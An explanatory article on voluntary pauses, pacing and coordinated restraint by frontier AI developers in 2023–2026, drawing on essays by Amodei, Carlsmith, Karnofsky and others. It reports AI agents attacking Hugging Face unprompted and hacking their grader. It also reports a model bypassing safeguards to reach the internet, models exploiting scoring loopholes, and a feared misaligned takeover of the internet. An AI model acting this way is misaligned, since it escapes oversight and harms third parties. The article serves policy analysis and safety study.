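# Voluntary pauses and restraint by AI developers as a safety measure

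## What voluntary restraint is and how it could make AI safer

Voluntary restraint in artificial intelligence is a developer's choice to delay, limit or forgo AI work when no law or contract requires it to. This choice matters most at frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the autumn of 2026, both companies delayed part of their own work for safety reasons and urged their rivals to accept limits too. People disagree about whether such choices make anyone safer and how far others can rely on them when nobody can enforce them.

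Much of the worry concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and that they also tried to hack the program that was grading their performance. The damage was small, but he fears that an equally misaligned, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei competes with OpenAI, so his account should be read with some care, though he adds that milder incidents of the same kind have happened at Anthropic.

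### Pausing and pacing

A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity, such as a training run, the internal use of a model or its release. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Amodei asks for pacing, by which he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more narrowly, as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. A company that does twice the safety work but still reaches the next capability level on the original date has paced itself in something like Amodei's sense, but not in the narrower one.

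A developer may pace itself by pausing part of its work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are compatible because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop developing AI.

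### The activities a developer can stop

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns from a large body of data by predicting what comes next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards it as the base of nearly everything else. He wrote that later techniques bring out what a pretrained model can do, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. One of those techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The company's own staff and systems then use the model, and the company releases it to customers. Companies often begin this internal use while still training the model.

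A developer that stops one of these activities can still make a lot of progress through the others. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi used figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 to show that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. On thezvi's reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but thezvi doubts it. If thezvi's reading is right, a ban on better pretraining would have slowed the company little in those years. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so the same ban would slow it more now.

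Withholding a release keeps a model away from customers, and from criminals who pose as customers, but the developer's own staff can still use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation at the time, so delaying a product launch would not have stopped them. Internal use also matters because developers now use their models to build more capable successors, which can then do the same, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei therefore wants the law to require a waiting period after training before a company may use a new model to improve later ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he proposes 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors.

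### Why a pause is not an alignment method

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. If a company stops training a model and puts it in secure storage, the weights don't change, so a model that was inclined to deceive its users in March will still be inclined to in September. Retraining it in the meantime may well improve its alignment, but the improvement would come from the retraining rather than the delay.

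In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats restraint as one of three factors that determine whether a civilisation copes with the problem of AI safety. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

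In Carlsmith's model, each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research widens the range, evaluation locates its edge, and restraint keeps the developer from going past it. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with slime on its walls that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety research), a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until the way is clear (restraint).

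A developer that pauses but does no safety work will face the same hazard when it resumes. If it is poor at evaluating risk, it may also stop too late, however sincerely it intends to stop. Carlsmith's term "capability restraint" is broader than voluntary restraint. It includes a single company's caution, but also government enforcement, limits on computing power, and protests or boycotts that change a company's decisions.

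### How a pause can still reduce risk

The most direct effect of a pause is to keep a model that may be dangerous out of use, so that it cannot attack a network or help anyone build a weapon. This protection lasts only as long as the pause, and it covers use inside the company only if the pause applies there too. It also depends on security, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model despite the developer's promise. Delaying a training run instead postpones the creation of a model that might be dangerous.

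A pause can also give safety research more time. In a later essay on restraint, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this the basic case, because safety progress takes time and will still take time even if AI systems come to do most of the research. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, the value of a month's delay depends on which models researchers have to study and whether the company assigns them to that work.

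Delaying AI also prolongs exposure to dangers it might remove. Carlsmith considers an idealised case in which all developers stop together and can restart whenever it is wise to. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he assumes a 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than about 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or individual lives. Carlsmith thinks a pause could quite easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades.

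In a calculation that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and arrives at a delay of a few years at most. This holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because the length of the delay depends on how fast the risk falls. Both men assume that every developer stops. If one developer stops alone, its researchers gain time to work on its own models while other developers' models keep improving, so a pause of the same length achieves less.

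Lastly, a pause can let people outside the company examine a model and take part in the decision about it. This work is slow, and a developer that releases a model within weeks of finishing it leaves little time for it. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which employees of frontier developers signed in July 2026, said that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time", among other things to strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Amodei likewise wants time for public deliberation about how society uses the technology. A more concrete list, printed in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, includes a well-funded body of independent auditors with plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies. Outsiders gain much less from a pause if they only read the company's own test results, or if they can object but not delay anything.

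### From private intention to law

Trusting a developer that nobody can compel means relying on a promise that one can neither check nor enforce. Developers have to rely on one another's promises in this way, as the public does. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Some promises of restraint require much more trust than others.

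A private intention requires the most trust from outsiders, if they can rely on it at all. Anthropic's decision to postpone its training run was private until the company announced it, and before then Anthropic could have dropped the plan without anyone outside noticing.

A public pledge at least gives critics something to quote. For example, OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods in which it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But it doesn't specify a level of danger at which the company would have to stop, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken its pledge.

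In a threshold commitment, a developer publishes a promise to stop or add safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls these if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay the model if necessary. X might be the ability to help develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example of such a commitment. Carlsmith thinks good restraint would resemble such a policy more than a single long pause, because the developer would have to meet a standard again at each level of capability and would know what it must do to be allowed to continue.

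In a joint agreement, several developers accept the same terms. For example, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, the labs agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, according to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. A joint agreement does not by itself remove the need for trust. When OpenAI proposed common capability limits in November, Diario TI pointed out that the proposal did not say who would verify that developers kept to the limits or what would happen to one that didn't.

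Law can make these promises enforceable by letting someone other than the developer verify compliance, impose the rules and penalise breaches. Amodei's proposed legislation, as Mathur summarises it, would have public agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and would let regulators block a release or even internal training. Any restraint that regulators required under such a law would no longer be voluntary.

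Checking and enforcing can also be separate. Amodei's embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, could check whether the company keeps a promise without having the power to enforce it. A firmer promise also doesn't necessarily require a company to give up more. For example, a company may lose weeks of work through a private decision but almost nothing through a formal agreement to draw up standards.

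### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.
- **September 2024:** the Carnegie Endowment publishes its primer on if-then commitments.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- **Late July 2026:** employees of frontier developers, more than 1,000 by the AI Futures Project's count, ask the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI.
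- **September 2026:** Amodei proposes pacing the frontier and commits Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models.
- **September 2026:** AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **22 November 2026:** Pachocki proposes capability limits that developers would agree not to cross until their means of monitoring improve, in an essay dated by Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).
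- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic announces the delay to its next model, and Amodei sets out principles for a law.
- **30 November 2026, some hours later:** Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people.

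## The case for a developer holding itself back

A developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model may be worth making even if nobody can enforce it. Holding the model back keeps it from doing harm for a while, whatever the developer's rivals do, and the rivals may decide to do the same. Dario Amodei makes this case at length in his two essays of autumn 2026. He also wants a law, but he helped found Anthropic in the belief that one careful company could make the whole industry safer.

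### What a company can do about its own models

Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed and depends heavily on the people who build it. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the model's safeguards and how well the developer tested them. A company's risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully it trained the model, how well it can see what is going on inside, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

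In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts much of this for today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that competent operations and moderate caution will also be enough for far more capable ones. If alignment is harder than that, a developer could take every precaution Amodei lists and still lose control. Researchers can settle the claim for existing models by comparing how often models with different safeguards misbehave or help an attacker, but nobody can yet run that comparison on a superintelligence.

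One developer's caution also doesn't directly make other developers' models safer. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If one developer cuts its own chance to 1%, the total falls only to about 15%, but if all four do, it falls to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Amodei's argument relies so much on rivals copying Anthropic.

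### The race to the top

Anthropic calls this copying the "race to the top". As Amodei describes it, Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition then pushes other companies to adopt it. He says the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry.

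Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic hires say they chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few such conversations those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

Rivals have adopted similar practices after Anthropic did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies resembling its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that is very good at exploiting software flaws, to selected cybersecurity firms. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.4-Cyber in a similarly limited way, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #164*. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly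 promised to accept them too (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

But the order of events doesn't show that Anthropic's example caused the others to act. A company with a model that can break into computers has its own reasons to be careful about who uses it. Recruiting records and internal discussions at the rival companies could settle this, but Amodei offers only his recollection. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever it is known for, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

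These examples also involve practices that are much less demanding than stopping work. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Anthropic also kept releasing models that autumn, so it had not set an example of holding back releases for Google to follow.

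### Leading the field also speeds it up

Amodei admits that his "race to the top" strategy involves a tension. It works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but that its record still vindicates the strategy.

Mowshowitz draws a less favourable conclusion from the same admission. He argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practice. He considers even Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the extra speed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) supports part of this argument by identifying OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies setting the pace of the field.

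Whether Anthropic has lowered the overall risk is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because it depends on how OpenAI and Google would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed. Researchers could at least check whether rivals launched products earlier or spent more in response to Anthropic's models, and compare that with the safety practices those rivals copied from Anthropic.

Mowshowitz's objection applies to building frontier models much more than to holding them back. A leader that delays its next model puts less pressure on everyone behind it. It risks losing influence, but Amodei and Mowshowitz differ mainly in degree about that risk. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz stresses that a company can pursue it while in second place or tied for first. If he is right, Anthropic could show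 considerably more restraint than it has and still have influence.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023 but is useful now, because today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He would spend the time on alignment, testing, more reliable operations and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

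Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation gives a more specific example in a post that thezvi reprints. Models often learn during training to exploit loopholes in how their work is scored. Shavit suggests removing every loophole from old training tasks, then training a model on the cleaned-up set to see whether it still cheats. This would show whether enough such effort can eliminate the problem. But he estimates that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on the alignment and control problems he considers critical. A delay would do little for those problems if the other researchers carried on as before.

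Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, saw 2023 differently from Amodei. He wrote that year that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best available models. One way to judge between the two views is to check how many alignment findings from 2023 still hold for the models of 2026. If most do, extra time in 2023 would have been useful.

A company also can't decide when to slow down based only on the fact that models are becoming more informative, because next year's models will presumably be more informative still. Amodei's argument needs the further claim that dangerous capabilities are close.

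One company can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from a coordinated slowdown. Freedom Bunker reports that he called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead and delays by six months, rivals that keep going will reach its next level of capability three months later than it would have. A developer acting alone can therefore postpone the world's arrival at a dangerous capability by no more than its lead, and a company in second place can't directly postpone it at all. Either company still gains time to make its own models safer, and others can use what it learns if it publishes the results.

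### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei rejects a full stop because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't be. According to The Indian Express, he also argues that American companies shouldn't slow down unilaterally if Chinese labs are free to keep advancing. His case for acting alone therefore covers delays that fit within America's lead, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months.

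The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving went further in August 2026, arguing in remarks that thezvi reprints that it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier lab to do capabilities research. His reasoning is that a lab would suffer from a catastrophe it caused, so if its own work is dangerous enough, it does better to stop even when its rivals continue. Its stopping also makes it easier for them to stop. Irving therefore denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, as the AI race is often described, where each side does better by carrying on whatever the other side does.

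Irving says his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. It also depends on how much of the danger goes away when one lab stops. In the example of the four developers, a lab that stops removes its own 5%. If the danger is instead that somebody will reach a certain capability before anyone knows how to control it, and a rival will get there three months later, stopping removes much less of the danger. Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving that labs had reached this point, though he was much less confident of that than two weeks earlier.

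### Promises tied to dangerous capabilities

Threshold commitments work in four steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability and chooses tests for it.
2. It sets a trigger, which is the test result that counts as having the capability.
3. It states which safeguards a model past the trigger must have, such as security against theft of the weights or filters that block dangerous requests.
4. If a model reaches the trigger before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses training or withholds the model until they are.

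The promises differ most in the last step. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted several of them in an August 2026 letter to the companies, which thezvi reprints. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Meta promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and "cannot be mitigated", wording that does not specify how long Meta may keep trying to mitigate the risk. OpenAI said that year that it would "halt further development" at its own critical level until strong safeguards were in place.

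A developer can delay a release until a specific safeguard is ready, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei gave this account in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz printed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Because the delay was tied to a safeguard, Anthropic knew what it had to build before release, which it would not have learned from a pause of fixed length.

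Karnofsky supported such policies in 2023 even though they weren't his first choice. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon, on something like the course they were then following. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global pause backed by regulation. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.)

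Since no such pause was on offer, he worried about what campaigners might get instead. A pause in only some countries could send researchers elsewhere. A ban on only large training runs would let companies keep improving their algorithms and buying chips, and progress could be extraordinarily fast when the ban ended. Loosely written rules could work like an honour system, in which the people most worried about the risks drop out and the least worried keep going.

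Karnofsky thought threshold commitments were a compromise that many more people could accept. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can agree to a pause that begins only when tests find danger, because they don't expect to have to pause. Someone who expects safety research to keep up can agree for much the same reason. Karnofsky hoped this would establish that some conditions justify a pause, after which people could argue about which ones. He thought regulation would still be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

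Karnofsky's worry about honour systems also applies here, because a threshold commitment restrains the company that wrote it, while a less worried rival can set a higher trigger or none. He also considered the danger that governments would treat company policies as sufficient. He expected lawmakers to treat the policies as a minimum where strong regulation had political support, and conditional pauses to be better than nothing where it didn't. Readers can check that prediction against the history of AI laws since 2023.

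Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, conceded that the early commitments were also often vague and thinly justified. He compared them to a minimum viable product, a first version that a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, so he wanted companies to try something and keep revising it. That is sensible for testing procedures, but a developer that may revise a promise can also weaken it just as it begins to constrain the developer. By Calvin's account, the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks.

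### Delay as a signal

A developer's restraint might also persuade others that the danger is real. AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, so a warning from one of them is weak evidence. A delay that loses the company money is stronger evidence.

The argument comes from the study of international relations, where governments face the same problem in convincing one another of their intentions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied it to AI in 2023 and defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. CSET distinguishes four kinds:

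- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as building a large testing facility.
- **Installment costs** fall due over time, such as continuing to submit to verification.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them later through its own actions. Investment in more interpretable models is one example.

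A threshold commitment ties a company's hands. A delayed release costs it sales for as long as the delay lasts.

Bayes' rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should change an observer's confidence, shows why a signal that requires sacrifice is stronger evidence of sincerity than one that doesn't. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to sincerely fear its models or to merely want to look responsible. Every sincere developer warns about the danger, and so do 90% of insincere ones, because a warning requires no sacrifice. Hearing a warning should raise the observer's confidence that the developer is sincere from 50% to only about 53%. Now suppose that 60% of sincere developers would accept a four-month delay, but only 10% of insincere ones would. Seeing a developer accept the delay should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to about 86%. These numbers are also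 invented, and even a sincere developer may be wrong about the danger.

The decision to hold back Anthropic's first model is some evidence that people respond in this way. In the summer of 2022, Amodei decided not to release Claude, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and a race began anyway. TIME reported that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Afterwards, however, many people in AI safety found Amodei more credible than others giving similar warnings, including Altman. These people were already worried about AI, so their reaction is weak evidence that a delay can convince a sceptic.

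Warnings alone have had a mixed reception. When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Amodei's September essay won over the heads of rival labs, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping's government called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto.

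For a delay to do better, outsiders must be able to see that it happened and that it was a serious sacrifice. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the first problem fakeability, meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run. He believes the company moved something, because it had disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. An index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that they saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

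The sacrifice also has to be large enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that a public commitment is convincing only if even an aggressive state would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise such a state could act restrained until it had the advantage and then break its word. The paper adds that the people in charge, and their aims, may change. Both problems also apply to companies. Six weeks of lost time may look small beside the profits from superintelligence. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, so it now has public shareholders who had no part in its earlier decisions.

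## The case for holding back only together

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and influence to rivals that keep going, and it can delay a dangerous capability by no more than its lead over them. If all the leading developers slow down equally, none loses its place and the delay can last much longer. Some people conclude that a developer should make the larger sacrifices only if its rivals make them too.

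OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In September 2026 it paused the training and testing of its most capable models on its own, and it later complained of the "real competitive cost". It now argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, but he hopes that the leading labs will limit the rate of progress together, with help from democratic governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

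A developer that will slow down only if others do always has an excuse to keep going. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made this point on the day that the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without the government, and said that otherwise people would know "this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies (quoted in Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). A conditional promise also doesn't require a company to do anything until others meet the condition, so outsiders can't easily tell a sincere promise from an excuse. They can judge more easily if the condition is precise enough for anyone to see when it has been met.

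### Two open letters

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

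The letter may even have made later warnings less persuasive. Later in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett wrote in *Coordinated pausing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI paper, that the letter had probably contributed to a backlash, because sceptics saw a gap between what the models of the time could do and the dangers the signatories described. They compared the risk to the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

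By Constantin's count, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask their employers to stop anything. One of their main worries was that AI systems might take over the design of their own successors while still misaligned.

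Some signatories went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes both men and reports that Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

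An employee's signature doesn't bind the employer, however. Company heads backed pacing themselves on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's first essay within nine hours. Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. But none of the three had agreed to terms, and Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through.

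### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett had already worked out many of those details in 2023. The letter of that year asked for a pause of fixed length starting immediately, whereas in their scheme developers stop only when a test finds a sufficiently dangerous capability, and they stop again each time it happens. It has five steps:

1. **Testing.** Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon.
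2. **Individual pausing.** If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. **Coordinated pausing.** The developer, an auditor or a regulator tells the other developers, and they pause their own work on similar models.
4. **Investigation.** The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
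5. **Resuming.** Developers restart only when they reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this might need to be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

OpenAI's pause of September 2026 resembled the second step. The company stopped after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). If the leading developers had agreed to coordinated pausing and this incident had counted as a failed test, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on similar models too, and OpenAI would have lost less ground to them.

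Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who checks on the developers:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks and enforces | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
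| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all the developers hire | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator that can investigate and impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start, because developers only need to publish their test results before a release. Outside researchers can then raise concerns and press for a pause. But Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions, because a developer may care more about money, prestige or national interest than about public pressure.

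A contract is firmer, but in many countries courts can't easily force a company to do what it has promised. A developer could therefore pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett suggest making penalties very large and tying them to revenue. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four leading companies founded in 2023, could require its members to promise to pause.

They consider the mutual auditor the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. The auditor could apply the same tests to everyone and warn developers about a failure, so they wouldn't have to speak to one another. But they admit that a company might hesitate to let one auditor make a decision that could cost it billions of dollars. In the long run they want the law to require pausing, but they expect that laws will take time and that companies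 may lobby to weaken them.

### Where the scheme could fail

The biggest gap in Alaga and Schuett's scheme is that it doesn't specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or how much two models must have in common to count as similar. They leave both questions to later research, but joint restraint depends on the answers. Suppose one developer's model fails a safety test for hacking ability. A rival with a model of about the same size but different training data could claim that its own model isn't similar and refuse to pause, and the scheme as it stands provides no way to show that the rival is wrong.

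Developers could also cheat by training a model to pass the tests without making it safe, or by having one version tested and releasing another. OpenAI's documentation showed that the GPT-4 it released differed from the version outsiders had examined. Auditors could guard against both by keeping some test questions secret and comparing the two versions' answers, but developers often keep changing a model after its release.

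Competition also gives developers reasons to misuse the pauses. A leader could trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and a developer that is behind could do the same to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hope that open testing and whistleblowers would make this too risky.

Even a pause that developers keep to might achieve less than it seems to. Some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make it more useful, so a developer could advance its models while doing only safety work. Alaga and Schuett also share Karnofsky's worry that capabilities could jump when a pause ends, so they want a pause to slow capabilities research as well as releases.

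In 2023 they also thought that people exaggerated the danger of China catching up. Their reasons were that pauses would be short, that export controls made advanced chips harder for Chinese firms to get, and that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models and risked trouble with the Communist Party if they did. The last reason looks weaker now that lists of frontier developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek. Amodei would still limit any joint pause among democracies to the length of America's lead over China.

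Alaga and Schuett say they are cautiously optimistic, but they acknowledge that their case rests on plausible reasoning because nobody had tried the scheme. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is good evidence of support for individual pausing, but much weaker evidence of support for joint schemes. One way of running joint schemes, in which labs scrutinise one another's work, was among the least popular ideas in the survey.

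### Promises that depend on other people

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back that binds only if named rivals, or enough other parties, do the same. It helps with the problem of who goes first, because nobody has to hold back until others have joined. Three examples show how much the wording of the condition matters, though one fits the definition only loosely.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would settle the specifics case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

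This clause depends on a rival's lead rather than its restraint. It doesn't specify who decides whether its conditions are met, so in practice OpenAI does. The company would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and it has strong reasons not to conclude either. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. The charter, including this promise, survived the company's later restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't repeat the promise and mention only collaborating with "other AGI efforts" when serious safety problems arise.

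*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes another approach, a pledge by researchers that would take effect once at least N employees of each frontier lab had signed it. Each signatory would then stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months by taking leave, walking out, or doing only safety research. A survey would come first, to find values of N and K that researchers could accept. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms.

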